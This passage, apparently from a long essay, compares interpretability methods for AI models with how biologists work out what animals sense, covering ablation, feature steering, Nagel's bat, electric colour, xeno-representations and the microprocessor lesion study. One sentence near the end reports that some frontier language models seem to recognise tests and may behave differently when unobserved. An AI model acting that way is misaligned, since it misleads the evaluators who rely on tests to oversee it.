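Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair isn't a reaction to damage. Suppose that one part adds 10 to the score and a later part, acting as a counterweight, subtracts 2, for a total of 8. The later part's contribution follows a fixed rule:

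contribution = 1 − 3 × (fraction of the first part's signal that remains)

The later part contributes −2 when the whole signal is present and +1 when none of it is. Ablation therefore lowers the total score from 8 to 1, a fall of 7 instead of 10. The later part follows the same rule in both cases, though the smaller fall can look like the result of a special response to the ablation.

In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later components responded reliably in this way, 52 by opposing the first part's signal and 16 by reinforcing it. They had selected components whose outputs concerned truth or falsehood, so the proportions may differ among other components. They note that setting the signal to zero tests only one level. An experimenter who varies the amount removed, as Gu and Last did with α, can see how the response changes with that amount as well as the end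 result.

GraphCast can also recover information about a storm after an ablation. Removing a storm feature in one layer doesn't remove the storm from the pressure and wind fields, which the model takes as input again at the next six-hour step. A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't show that a feature is unimportant.

This objection is at least as serious for lesion studies. The treated pigeons, for example, still homed normally in sunshine. Animals can also heal or learn new strategies in the weeks after an operation, while a model's settings stay fixed unless someone retrains it.

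### The right lever with the wrong label

A feature named after the inputs that activate it may not affect the output in the way its name suggests. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that the features that best match a concept in a language model's input are often relatively poor at steering its output towards that concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature's effects can also depend on context. A successful test in one setting therefore may not predict the feature's effect in another.

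In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features in two language models that were most active where the text contained a disclaimer about being an AI. Steering with these features eventually produced a contemplative tone in one model and a collective "we" in the other, so labeling them as AI-disclaimer features described when they were active but not what they caused.

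Steering can also produce the expected result when a direction has the wrong label. When Fear and colleagues added their vortex direction to a simulation of reacting chemicals, which contains no fluid vortices, spiral patterns appeared. The label "vortex" fit the direction's effect in fluids but was too narrow, since the direction may have more to do with spirals or rotation in general.

Gu and Last call their labels statistical associations. Amplifying the convection feature deepens a storm, but so might amplifying a feature for moist air, or for intense storms of any kind. To distinguish these possibilities, one could amplify the feature in a cluster of tropical thunderstorms with no rotation. A convection feature should strengthen the rising air and the rain without creating a cyclone.

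A lesion study avoids this problem if it claims only that the animal needs the damaged part. It arises again when biologists stimulate a part and name it after the result. For example, if stimulating the prepacemaker cells of *Eigenmannia* raised the fish's frequency, the result would not show whether the cells signal a lower-frequency neighbour or command the fish to raise its frequency.

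## Describing what a system represents when no human word fits

Researchers can locate a feature in a model, raise or lower it and measure what changes, and still have no good name for it. Biologists face the same difficulty with unfamiliar senses. When an insect larva changes the shape of an electric fish's pulse, the fish detects something that no everyday word describes, because people have never needed such a word.

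It is easy to confuse what it is like for an animal to have a sense, if it is like anything, with what the sense represents, which philosophers call its content. Thomas Nagel's argument about bats concerns experience, and it leaves content much more open to scientific study than people often assume.

### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences. Yet most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, shrieking and detecting the echoes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

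1. An animal is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that animal. Nagel assumes that bats are conscious.
2. Sonar works unlike any human sense, and we have no reason to think it feels like anything we can experience or imagine.
3. Human imagination draws its material from human experience. If I imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, I learn only what it would be like for me to behave like a bat.
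4. People can therefore form only a sketchy idea of a bat's experience. They can say that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, but not how it is for the bat.
5. Facts about experience belong to a point of view, and only a creature similar enough to take up that point of view can fully understand them.
6. Science becomes more objective by depending less on any one point of view. If it does this with experience, it leaves out what it was trying to explain.

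Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how a physical theory could account for experience. He didn't conclude that experience isn't physical, and he saw no similar obstacle to learning how a bat's brain works. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees, so a blind person who detects objects by the echoes of a tapping cane might have a rough idea of what sonar is like.

Nagel's example of lightning shows why we can study what an animal's sense represents without knowing what the experience is like. A Martian scientist without vision could never know how lightning looks to us, but could understand the electrical discharge as well as we do. Biologists likewise can't feel the inclination of the magnetic field, but they can measure it with instruments, and Nagel's argument doesn't rule out showing that a robin's heading depends on it.

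### What physiology can say about a point of view

Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, replied that neuroscience can bring us closer to an animal's experience. At the least, it sets limits on what that experience could include. For example, monkeys can't detect infrared light, so infrared presumably makes no difference to how things look to them.

Akins also suggested, much more boldly, that the little brown bat might have no point of view if a simple control system guides its flight. Areas of the bat's auditory cortex specialise in particular quantities, such as the distance or speed of a target. She compared these areas to instruments on a control panel and imagined a pilot who reads them and works the wings. A simple control system could replace the pilot, for instance by turning the bat sharply upwards whenever something large looms ahead. If the bat works like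 this, its sonar may not represent moths and trees as objects at all.

*Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* argues that bats are more flexible than this. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat doesn't restart its search, so it seems to remember what it was chasing. Bats can also distinguish types of tree by their echoes. They use their eyes more than biologists once thought, and in dim light, partly deafened little brown bats avoided strings two millimetres thick. A bat's vision might therefore represent objects even if its sonar did not.

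This evidence weakens Akins's claim about what bats represent. To get from representation to experience, she also needs a theory of consciousness, which recordings from a bat's brain can't provide. Her more modest point, that physiology constrains what an experience can be like, is hard to dispute. Nagel himself called for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of an experience to creatures incapable of having it.

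Akins also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate how an experience feels from what it represents (its content). In her abstract of *A Bat Without Qualities*, she argues that nobody can explain what a "purely qualitative" experience of a complex scene would be, even though feeling and content seem separable when someone hears middle C. Dretske went further and held that felt qualities are themselves representational. Bailey (2018), in *What is it Like to See a Bat?*, objects that Dretske's definition is either too liberal or depends on requirements that are hard to defend. If Akins or Dretske is right, an account of content is already a partial account of experience. Experimenters can test for content without settling this question, because the tests are the same either way.

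### Does a sense have to report on the world?

In 1996 Akins challenged the assumption that senses exist to represent properties of the world. Her main example was the sense of temperature. If you keep one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in the same tepid water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The number of temperature receptors also varies across the skin, so the same object can produce a stronger signal in one place than in another.

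A single receptor is also a poor thermometer. A cold receptor might fire fastest at 27°C and more slowly on either side, so it fires at the same rate at 20°C and 34°C. Akins called such systems "narcissistic" because their signals concern how a stimulus affects the animal rather than the stimulus's own properties. A change that could damage the skin matters more to the animal than the exact temperature of the water.

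This is a useful warning against assuming that an animal must represent some quantity from a physics textbook. The signal may still have an exact description, but that description may have to include facts about the animal, as with the mormyrid cells whose firing depends on the difference between actual and predicted input. For temperature, it would include the skin's recent temperature and how fast that is changing. Whether such a signal represents anything depends on how the rest of the animal uses it.

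### What the animal experiments leave open

Experiments on robins, fish and hummingbirds don't show what, if anything, the animals experience. A robin might be conscious of the magnetic field, or it might merely turn in response to it. If it is conscious of the field, the field might look like a pattern, feel like a pull or resemble nothing that people know. Finding the receptor in the eye wouldn't settle this either, since some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can respond correctly to objects they say they can't see.

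Two animals might pass all the same tests and still have different experiences, but biologists can agree on which senses the animals have. Gray (2012) describes the philosopher Brian Keeley's proposal to identify senses as neuroethologists do, without using what an experience feels like as a criterion.

### Exact descriptions without everyday words

Biologists have several ways to specify a variable that has no ordinary name. One is a ratio, such as the slope-to-amplitude ratio that the elephantnose fish probably uses to judge distance. Another is a direction of rotation. *Eigenmannia* can tell whether a neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own from the way amplitude and timing change together. A short formula captures this. Let *a* be the amplitude's distance above or below its undisturbed value of 1, and let *t* be how early the wave is in microseconds. For two successive moments,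 calculate

a₁ × t₂ − a₂ × t₁

In the earlier example with a neighbour at 404 Hz, the wave began 0.20 above its undisturbed amplitude and exactly on time. A quarter of a beat later, it was 0.02 above and 79 microseconds early. The formula gives 0.20 × 79 − 0.02 × 0 = 15.8, and the same result for the other three quarters of the beat. With a neighbour at 396 Hz, all four results are −15.8, and the sign of the result is the variable that matters to the fish.

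The colours a hummingbird sees need to be described by their position in a space. Any light produces four numbers, one for the amount each type of cone catches. Dividing each number by the total gives four shares that add up to 1, so three of them determine the fourth. This means every colour can be plotted inside a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners, one for each cone type. If the ultraviolet, blue, green and red cones catch 40, 10, 40 and 10 units of light, the shares are 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and the point lies close to the edge between the ultraviolet and green corners. Doubling the brightness doubles all four catches, so the shares stay the same and the point doesn't move.

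No language has a common word for that colour, but two laboratories can agree on its position and build lamps that produce it. Humans can also see differences that their own language doesn't name. English speakers can tell lighter blue from darker blue, although English, unlike Russian, has no separate basic words for them.

### Electric colour

Sometimes biologists borrow a word instead. They say that the elephantnose fish recognises food by its "electric colour". The fish emits an electric pulse with a positive peak followed by a negative one. Stones and metal change both peaks in about the same proportion, while living things change the negative peak more. The following example uses invented numbers and starts with a pulse whose peaks both have a size of 1.

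| Object | Positive peak | Negative peak | Change in overall strength | Change in the ratio of the peaks | Electric colour (shape change ÷ strength change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small larva | 1.01 | 1.03 | 2% | 1.9% | about 1 |
| Large larva | 1.02 | 1.06 | 4% | 3.8% | about 1 |
| Piece of metal | 1.02 | 1.02 | 2% | 0% | 0 |

The large larva changes the pulse's strength twice as much as the small one, but the two have nearly the same electric colour. When Gottwald and colleagues plotted the two kinds of change for real animals and plants, the points fell on five lines, one each for ordinary fish, electric fish, water plants, midge larvae and other insect larvae. An object's electric colour also stayed the same whether they recorded it at the fish's chin or at the side of its head.

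The comparison with colour has some scientific value. Visual colour and electric colour both depend on comparing signals from different types of receptor. One of the fish's receptor types responds to strength alone, and another responds to strength and shape together, so the brain must subtract one signal from the other to isolate the shape. The fish's field is also stronger around some parts of its body than others, much as daylight is uneven, but electric colour stays stable. The comparison also suggests experiments, such as testing whether the fish still recognises a larva against an unusual background.

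The comparison with colour can also mislead. The electric colour that Gottwald and colleagues measured is a single number, whereas a hummingbird's colour space has three dimensions, so there is no reason to expect an electric version of bee purple. Visual colour usually belongs to a surface, but electric colour depends on the structure of an animal's cells, so it is harder to disguise with a change of pigment. The fish also produces the pulse itself, so an object would probably have a different electric colour for a species with a different pulse.

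Gottwald and colleagues say that metal and plastic have no electric colour, although their formula gives both a value of zero. Only behaviour could show whether the fish treats zero as colourless or as one more colour. The experiments show that the fish chooses food by this ratio, but not whether larvae look a certain way to it, as the word "colour" might suggest.

### Xeno-representations

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether AI models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these *xeno-representations*, and they define them with three sets:

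- *M* contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses.
- *H* is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts.
- *X* is the rest of M, and its members are the xeno-representations.

A difference between internal states belongs in M only if the model's activity reliably tracks some regularity and reproducibly affects what the model does. Dretske also requires that a representation can be wrong, but Pierucci and colleagues don't.

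It is useful to distinguish *designating* a representation from *interpreting* it. Designating a representation means specifying which one is under study, for example by giving its coordinates or a procedure that finds it. Interpreting it means saying in human terms what it represents. Biologists can often designate a representation long before they can interpret it. For example, they can describe the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of sperm whales' calls but know little about what most of the calls are for.

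Pierucci and colleagues propose three marks of a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
- Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, although the structure itself is stable.

They also ask for controls, such as interventions of the same size in random directions, and for tests on data that wasn't used to come up with the candidate.

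The last mark is weaker than the definition, since a feature can resist interpretation just because nobody has tried the right map or experiment. The three marks can't distinguish that case from one where people have no adequate concept. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

Their examples are hypothetical, and one shows how hard it is to say what counts as an "adequate" concept. An "echoid" makes distant words in a text more likely to share a feature of spelling. It is first on their list of possible xeno-representations, yet they say human terms can describe it completely. People can understand an echoid, but they lack a familiar category for it or a reason to care about it.

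### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that models have more possible distinctions than people can describe:

1. At any moment, part of a model is in some internal state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A property of these states is a set of them. For instance, "the second number is above 3" is the set of all states in which that is true.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols. One can put all possible descriptions in a single list, starting with the shortest, so mathematicians call them countable.
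4. Each description picks out at most one property, so the properties that people can describe are countable too.
5. If there are infinitely many states, no list can contain every property.
6. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

The fifth step is Cantor's theorem. To prove it, we take any list of properties and construct one that is missing from it. We pair each property on the list with a different state, and the new property includes that state exactly when the listed property doesn't. The new property then differs from each one on the list in at least one state, so it can't be on the list.

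Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has finitely many states and every property has a finite description, even if it is only a list of the states it includes. But that description can be too long to write down. Three numbers that can each be 0 or 1 have 8 possible states and 2⁸, or 256, properties, because each property either includes or excludes each state. If each of the 64 numbers in an embedding could take 256 values, there would be about 10¹⁵⁴ states. Describing an arbitrary property by list would take a yes or no for each state, far more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

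The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that a trained model uses any property that people can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that whether models do so is an empirical question. The argument applies equally to a mercury thermometer, which nobody thinks contains concepts beyond human understanding. If the height of the mercury can vary continuously, the thermometer too has more properties than anyone could describe.

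A stronger objection is that anything a real model computes has a finite description. The model's settings and code are finite, and so is an instruction such as "run this model and check whether feature 731 is above 3". Any xeno-representation that researchers could designate would therefore be describable. The infinite version of the argument proves that some properties are indescribable, but no such procedure could ever pick those out. A real feature might still lack a description short enough for a person to understand and use, but counting properties can't show whether it does.

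The same caution applies to another of their examples. If a model stores "love" and "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem" as two points, there is always a point halfway between them. They agree that this midpoint is uninteresting unless it systematically affects what the model does.

### Are models of sensor data a better test?

Pierucci and colleagues limit their scope to large language models. These models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so much of what they represent should match human concepts. Models of radar, weather or chemical signals are less likely to divide the world as people do. The paper also cites models that learn from touch sensors and from electronic noses, which identify a smell by how an array of gas sensors responds over time. It treats them as a precedent for mapping and using a learned structure before anyone can translate it.

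Sensor models are also easier to check. When nobody can name a language model's feature, researchers can usually check it only against more text or more human judgement. They can compare a weather model's feature with pressure, moisture or the output of a physical simulation, so failing to find a match after many comparisons is more informative. GraphCast's grid-locked feature, for example, matters to the forecast but matches no known atmospheric quantity, though researchers can at least partly describe it by its link to the model's mesh.

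The evidence is weaker for the satellite features that match no map, because nobody has shown that AlphaEarth uses them. Even a successful search in sensor data might not produce a xeno-representation, because the physics that makes the test stricter also gives researchers more ways to describe what they find.

### New concepts and new words

People have often acquired concepts they once lacked. Nagel's example is transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets. He says they would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them. Nagel also thought some facts might remain beyond us however long our species lasted. But the lack of a word today is poor evidence of a permanent limit, since biologists once had no words for what they now call an "inclination compass" and "electric colour".

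In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and AI models need new words for concepts they don't yet share. They added made-up words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

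In a second paper that year, written with Oyvind Tafjord, they asked models to explain the new words in ordinary English. They tested each explanation by giving it to the model in place of the new word and checking whether it had a similar effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that a person would think unrelated but that change the model's behaviour in much the same way. So a word can work well for controlling a model even if people can't tell what it means. Most of the concepts were also familiar, such as length and flattery, so these experiments don't show that people can learn a concept that only the model had.

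Chess offers more direct evidence. In research published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues, including Kim, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They chose positions that illustrated these concepts and showed four grandmasters how AlphaZero would play them. All four then did better on new positions. Although the group was very small and practice may account for some of the improvement, the result suggests that experts can learn from a machine's concept through examples, even when nobody can define it well.

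Another approach measures how much ordinary language leaves out. Pierucci and colleagues describe natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text and then try to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text has preserved. The lost information might be a good place to look for xeno-representations, although it could also be lost because the translator is poor. A good reconstruction doesn't prove that people understand the text, since the text might work as a code that only the reconstructing half of the system can interpret.

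Pierucci and colleagues distinguish their proposal from work by Artiles and colleagues (2026) on "alien science", meaning coherent research ideas that existing scientific communities are unlikely to think of. People can understand such an idea once someone states it. The disagreement is about whether people could understand all of a model's distinctions in the same way. The known examples so far suggest that they could, but these are also the examples that people managed to understand.

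### Using a feature that has no name

An auditor can use a feature without interpreting it. Suppose feature 731 of a flood model is active on 4% of pixels. Ground measurements show that the model is wrong about 22% of those pixels and 3% of the others, for an overall error rate of 3.76%. Manually checking only the pixels where the feature is active would catch nearly a quarter of all the errors (0.88 of the 3.76 percentage points).

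This works even if the feature doesn't cause the errors. To test whether it does, the auditor can change the feature's activity on new images and see whether the errors become less common. The feature's typical value on similar pixels without errors is a better comparison than zero because, as Pierucci and colleagues note, a value of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the representation is absent.

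The auditor should record exactly how to find the feature, which inputs activate it, how each output changes with its strength, and which version of the model it belongs to. The version matters because number 731 may refer to something else after retraining. The auditor can also set an alarm for activity outside the tested range.

Without a name for what a feature represents, an auditor mainly lacks a way to predict what will happen in untested conditions. If someone discovered that feature 731 follows wet snow, the auditor would expect errors during the spring thaw in mountains where nobody has taken measurements. Until then, the auditor has evidence only about places and seasons like those tested, and should approve the model only for those.

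## Does the reasoning carry over from animals to AI models?

An auditor who tests a weather model by moving the weather around it is borrowing a method from biologists. The case for borrowing runs as follows:

1. Biologists used these strategies to find out what animals detect with senses that people lack.
2. The strategies worked because certain conditions held.
3. AI models meet the same conditions.
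4. The strategies should therefore work on AI models.

Five conditions seem to have mattered in the animal research:

- The animal has a natural task that tells the investigator what the sense is for.
- The animal stays much the same from one test to the next.
- The experimenter can vary one property of the signal at a time and still produce something the animal might meet in the wild.
- Some behaviour reveals which property the animal detects.
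- The physics of the signal is known independently of the animal.

### Studying machines as animals

The idea is older than today's AI models. Around 1990, Randall Beer and colleagues built a simulated insect with an artificial nervous system, then damaged parts of that system to see how the insect's walking changed. Its faster gaits came from the central controller, while the slower ones depended more on sensory signals. Chen, Hwu and colleagues review work of this kind in *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* (2020) and argue that robots with simulated brains could help explain AI, because a researcher can record the entire network while the robot behaves.

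In *Multilevel interpretability of artificial neural networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues called on AI researchers to borrow more widely from neuroscience, including neuroethology. Neuroscientists had already spent decades on problems such as choosing the right unit to study. Some methods had already crossed over to AI. For example, a linear probe is essentially a technique that neuroscientists use on brain scans (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

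Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied AI agents much as biologists study foraging animals. The agents had to find food and water and avoid predators in a large simulated landscape, but could see only a small area around them. They first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. Agents without extra training in tracking their own position did worse in large landscapes but not in small ones. A test of how well the network could predict the agent's position explained this difference, while reward scores did not.

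This is a favourable case because the researchers designed the landscape for studying foraging. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) also recommends studying what agents do in context, not only their internals. Neither work is mainly about signals that people can't perceive.

### How well did the strategies work on animals?

Biologists have worked out only some of what animals perceive. Experiments established that sharks hunt by electric fields and that bees see colour, but biologists have proposed magnetic receptors since 1882 without agreeing on one. Results suggesting that fruit flies sense magnetic fields failed to replicate, and the claim that kestrels find voles by seeing ultraviolet light from their urine stood for 18 years before anyone measured the urine and the raptors' eyes. Famous experiments are also mostly successes, so they make the methods look more reliable than they are.

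Controlled tests of behaviour have a better record than searches for the part of the animal responsible for it. Biologists have rarely traced a behaviour from signal to neurons. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) describes the work on jamming avoidance in electric fish as perhaps the most complete account of this kind for any vertebrate. The premise is therefore stronger for whether an animal is sensitive to a stimulus, and to which variable in it, than for how the animal encodes and uses that information.

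### Were these conditions the reason?

Nobody has systematically tried the strategies with and without each condition, so the second premise is a hypothesis. Some evidence comes from experiments that lacked a condition. For years, researchers tested electric fish with signals that covered the whole body. Krakauer and colleagues explain that fish treat such signals as communication, because prey disturb the field only locally. When researchers switched to local signals, they found that the hindbrain processed these signals differently.

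Control and realism often conflict in experiments. *Fantastic beasts and how to study them* (Ding, Fox and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that auditory neurons extract more information from natural sounds than from the pure tones that laboratories use. Some butterfly neurons also change their sensitivity to direction when the butterfly flies.

Knowing the natural task may be less essential. Watanabe and Takeda discovered the jamming avoidance response with an artificial current, and could only guess what the response was for. Knowing the task later helped other researchers interpret it.

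### Do AI models meet them?

An auditor seems at first to know more about a model's task than a biologist knows about an animal's. Kalmijn had to work out what a shark's electric sense is for, whereas a model's developers wrote down its training objective, usually a formula for the error that training reduces. The developers also have the training data, which an auditor can search for shortcuts the model might have learned.

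The objective still doesn't specify how the model reduces the error. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Likewise, an animal's task doesn't determine how its brain performs it. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds by the difference in arrival time at their two ears, but Krakauer and colleagues report that the two species use different circuits and methods of calculation.

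A training objective can also differ from the user's purpose. A radar classifier that recognises vehicles by the ground around them does well on its training objective, because the ground predicts the right answer. Evolution likewise favours any cue that works, but people don't rely on a robin's senses to do a task for them. An auditor has to judge the model by the user's purpose, which may not have influenced its training.

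Some models, such as AlphaEarth, have many uses, and an audit for one doesn't cover the others. Models also lack an evolutionary history that could suggest what a part is for. Biologists learned a lot by comparing *Eigenmannia* with *Sternopygus*, which has similar cells but no jamming avoidance. A developer can create relatives of a model by retraining it on different data. This gives a cleaner comparison than evolution provides, but it is expensive for a large model.

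Models are easier to test than animals in one respect, because a model stays the same until someone retrains it. An auditor can run each test on an identical copy, so no test affects the next, whereas an animal changes during an experiment. For example, briefly silencing one song area in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same area the bird recovers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use this example to show that the immediate effect of an intervention may come from disturbing other circuits.

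They also review evidence that when a language model is retrained, its general procedure for a task often stays similar while the components that carry it out change. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can also have different features, even when each set as a whole covers much the same part of the model's activity. An auditor should therefore expect a behavioural finding to carry over to a new version more often than the location of a particular feature, and should retest both.

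Some frontier language models of 2026 show signs of recognising when they are being tested. This is a separate threat to stability, because they may behave differently when nobody is testing them. A narrow model that scores satellite images is much less likely to recognise a test.

An auditor can change any input number exactly, but keeping the result realistic is harder. Drought changes a crop's reflectance and its radar echo together, so changing only one may produce a field that could not exist. Generated images can be unrealistic too. The Transmitter's *Seeing the world as animals do* recommends AI-generated video for simulating an animal's view, but warns that the scenes sometimes break the laws of physics in subtle ways. People would find such faults even harder to notice in a radar image.

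The last two conditions depend on the model. An auditor can measure a flood score as a behaviour, but an embedding has no behaviour until someone chooses a task for it. Physics helps more with sensor models than with language models. It predicted that an electric fish would misjudge the distance to a sphere, and it can predict how wet soil will change a radar echo. No comparable theory predicts how a language model should respond to a sentence.

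### Complete access to a microprocessor

An auditor's greatest advantage over a biologist is access to the system being studied. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, with no laboratory work. They can also remove any neuron exactly and then restore it. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* explains that removing even a single neuron from an animal is difficult.

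In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how useful such access is by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation reproduced all 3,510 switching transistors that others had mapped from photographs of the chip. The "behaviours" they studied were the start-up of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

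Engineers know how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using arithmetic circuits and small stores called registers. A successful analysis would have discovered this organisation.

Jonas and Kording first fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Fixing any one of 1,560 transistors this way stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest had no effect.

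None of those 186 transistors is specialised for a game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that presumably matters more to one game's start-up than to another's. Jonas and Kording call the result "grossly misleading", since it would be easy to conclude from it that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors".

Recordings had the same weakness. Jonas and Kording found that the activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five transistors they show had no direct part in setting that brightness. They suspect that both changed with the stage of the game. They also reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some of which closely followed real signals, such as the clock and the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory.

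Many of these findings were correct. The chip does encode the clock, and *Donkey Kong* does need certain transistors. But the methods did not show what each part does or how the parts work together.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

Krakauer and colleagues reply that the study included no real behaviour. It analysed ten seconds of each game with nobody playing and tested no hypothesis about what the processor had to achieve. An engineer trying to copy the machine would first study how the score, the moving figures and the joystick are related, and then how the chip produces those relations.

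Jonas and Kording partly agree. They say the lesions would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known to expect one. But studying a game may not be enough either. The same game could run on a differently organised chip, so the game's rules can't determine how this chip works. Nobody has shown that studying the game would lead researchers to the fetch-and-decode cycle.

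A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, makes a different objection. Engineers design the levels of a computer to be independent so that one program can run on many chips, so a transistor's activity has little to do with the game the chip is running. Training adjusts all the parts of a neural network together to reduce a single measure of error, which may tie their activity more closely to the inputs and outputs. This could explain why researchers find so many more interpretable units in AI models than in a processor.

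The explanation is plausible, but an interpretable unit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random dictionary for AlphaEarth also had features that matched types of land. The essay concludes that researchers can find and steer variables in both brains and language models, but can't yet fully explain either system.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticize the practice of removing one part at a time. They studied a small network that played *Space Invaders* modestly well, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play. Removing one neuron and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than cutting any other connection. Perhaps the neuron sends misleading signals without that connection, which it can't do once it has been removed.

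They then removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. Suppose a network scores 10 with either of two parts and 0 with neither. Removing either part alone leaves the score at 10, so neither seems to matter. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the parts are added in every possible order. Each part adds 10 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each gets a value of 5. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in their network.

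Combined interventions have settled similar questions in animals. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements. When researchers briefly silenced it on one side, the planning activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover in time, which suggests that each side can restore the other.

This method improves on single lesions but still measures how much a part contributes, not what it does. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample 1,000 orderings of the parts even for their tiny network.

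### A model with a known answer

The microprocessor was a good test because Jonas and Kording could check the results against the right answer. AI researchers usually can't do this, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says they have no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

Researchers often claim that a small set of components in a model, called a circuit, does a particular job. To check, they replace the signals from everything else and see whether the circuit still produces the right output. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this check on language models, including benchmark cases with known mechanisms. They compared pairs of circuits found by four automated search methods. In 13% to 24% of cases, depending on the method, the circuit that behaved worse got the better result on a standard score. They suggest that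 replacing the other signals changes the conditions in which the circuit normally works.

An equivalent test for sensor models would start with a small network whose settings a designer has chosen by hand. The network might calculate a flood score from green and near-infrared light. The designer would also plant a shortcut, such as raising the score whenever one radar channel is noisy. Auditors who didn't know the design would try to find both the formula and the shortcut, and false claims should count against them as much as misses.

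Such a hand-built network would be tidier than a trained one, so the designer should also train networks on simulated images labelled by the same two rules. The designer would know which cues are available to these networks and how informative the cues are, but not exactly how the networks combine them. If auditors found the planted shortcut only in the hand-built network, they would have little reason to trust their methods on a commercial model.

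### Auditing an imagined crop-stress model

Suppose a water agency wants to irrigate the driest wheat first. A company offers a model that uses six weeks of satellite images, in two near-infrared bands and two radar channels, to give each field a stress score from 0 to 100. The model, the fields and all the numbers below are invented.

The auditor first writes down that the score should track a shortage of water in the leaves. She then reads the training records and finds that the labels came from farmers' reports of drought damage, which farmers with irrigation equipment rarely filed. That equipment includes long metal pipes that produce strong radar echoes, so the model may have learned to detect the pipes. The audit would stop here if the company's labels measured something else, such as low yield from any cause.

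To test *sensitivity*, the agency leaves half of each of 40 fields, chosen by coin toss, unwatered for three weeks. The dry halves score 62 on average and the watered halves 35. Soil, weather and equipment are the same on both sides, so they can't explain the difference. Adding pipes to images of dry fields lowers the score by only 2 points. The audit would stop if the two halves scored about the same, or if adding pipes lowered the score by roughly 20 points.

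The auditor next looks for the *stimulus variable*, the property of the input that the score depends on. Wilting wheat usually reflects less near-infrared light, and radar echoes usually weaken as plants and soil dry out, so the score could depend on the near-infrared reflectance, the latest radar echo or the average echo over three weeks. She finds real fields where these three don't vary together, and staff measure the water in the leaves there.

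| Wheat | Near-infrared | Latest radar echo | Three-week radar average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watered | high | strong | strong | 35 |
| Unwatered | low | weak | weak | 62 |
| Watered but diseased | low | strong | strong | 37 |
| Unwatered, with a light shower on the last day | low | strong | weak | 60 |

Disease lowers the near-infrared reflectance and a shower strengthens the latest echo, but neither changes the score much. The three-week average fits all four rows, although the model might also require low near-infrared reflectance. The audit would stop if the score followed none of the candidates, because the auditor could not predict where the model would fail.

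For *encoding*, she trains a probe to read the three-week average from the layer just before the score, which has only 16 numbers. On fields in a province she didn't use for training, the probe's readings correlate with the true average at 0.93, compared with 0.41 in an untrained copy of the model. If the two correlations were similar, she would stop claiming anything about what the model had learned to encode. She could still rely on the behavioural results, since the information might be present in a form her probe can't read.

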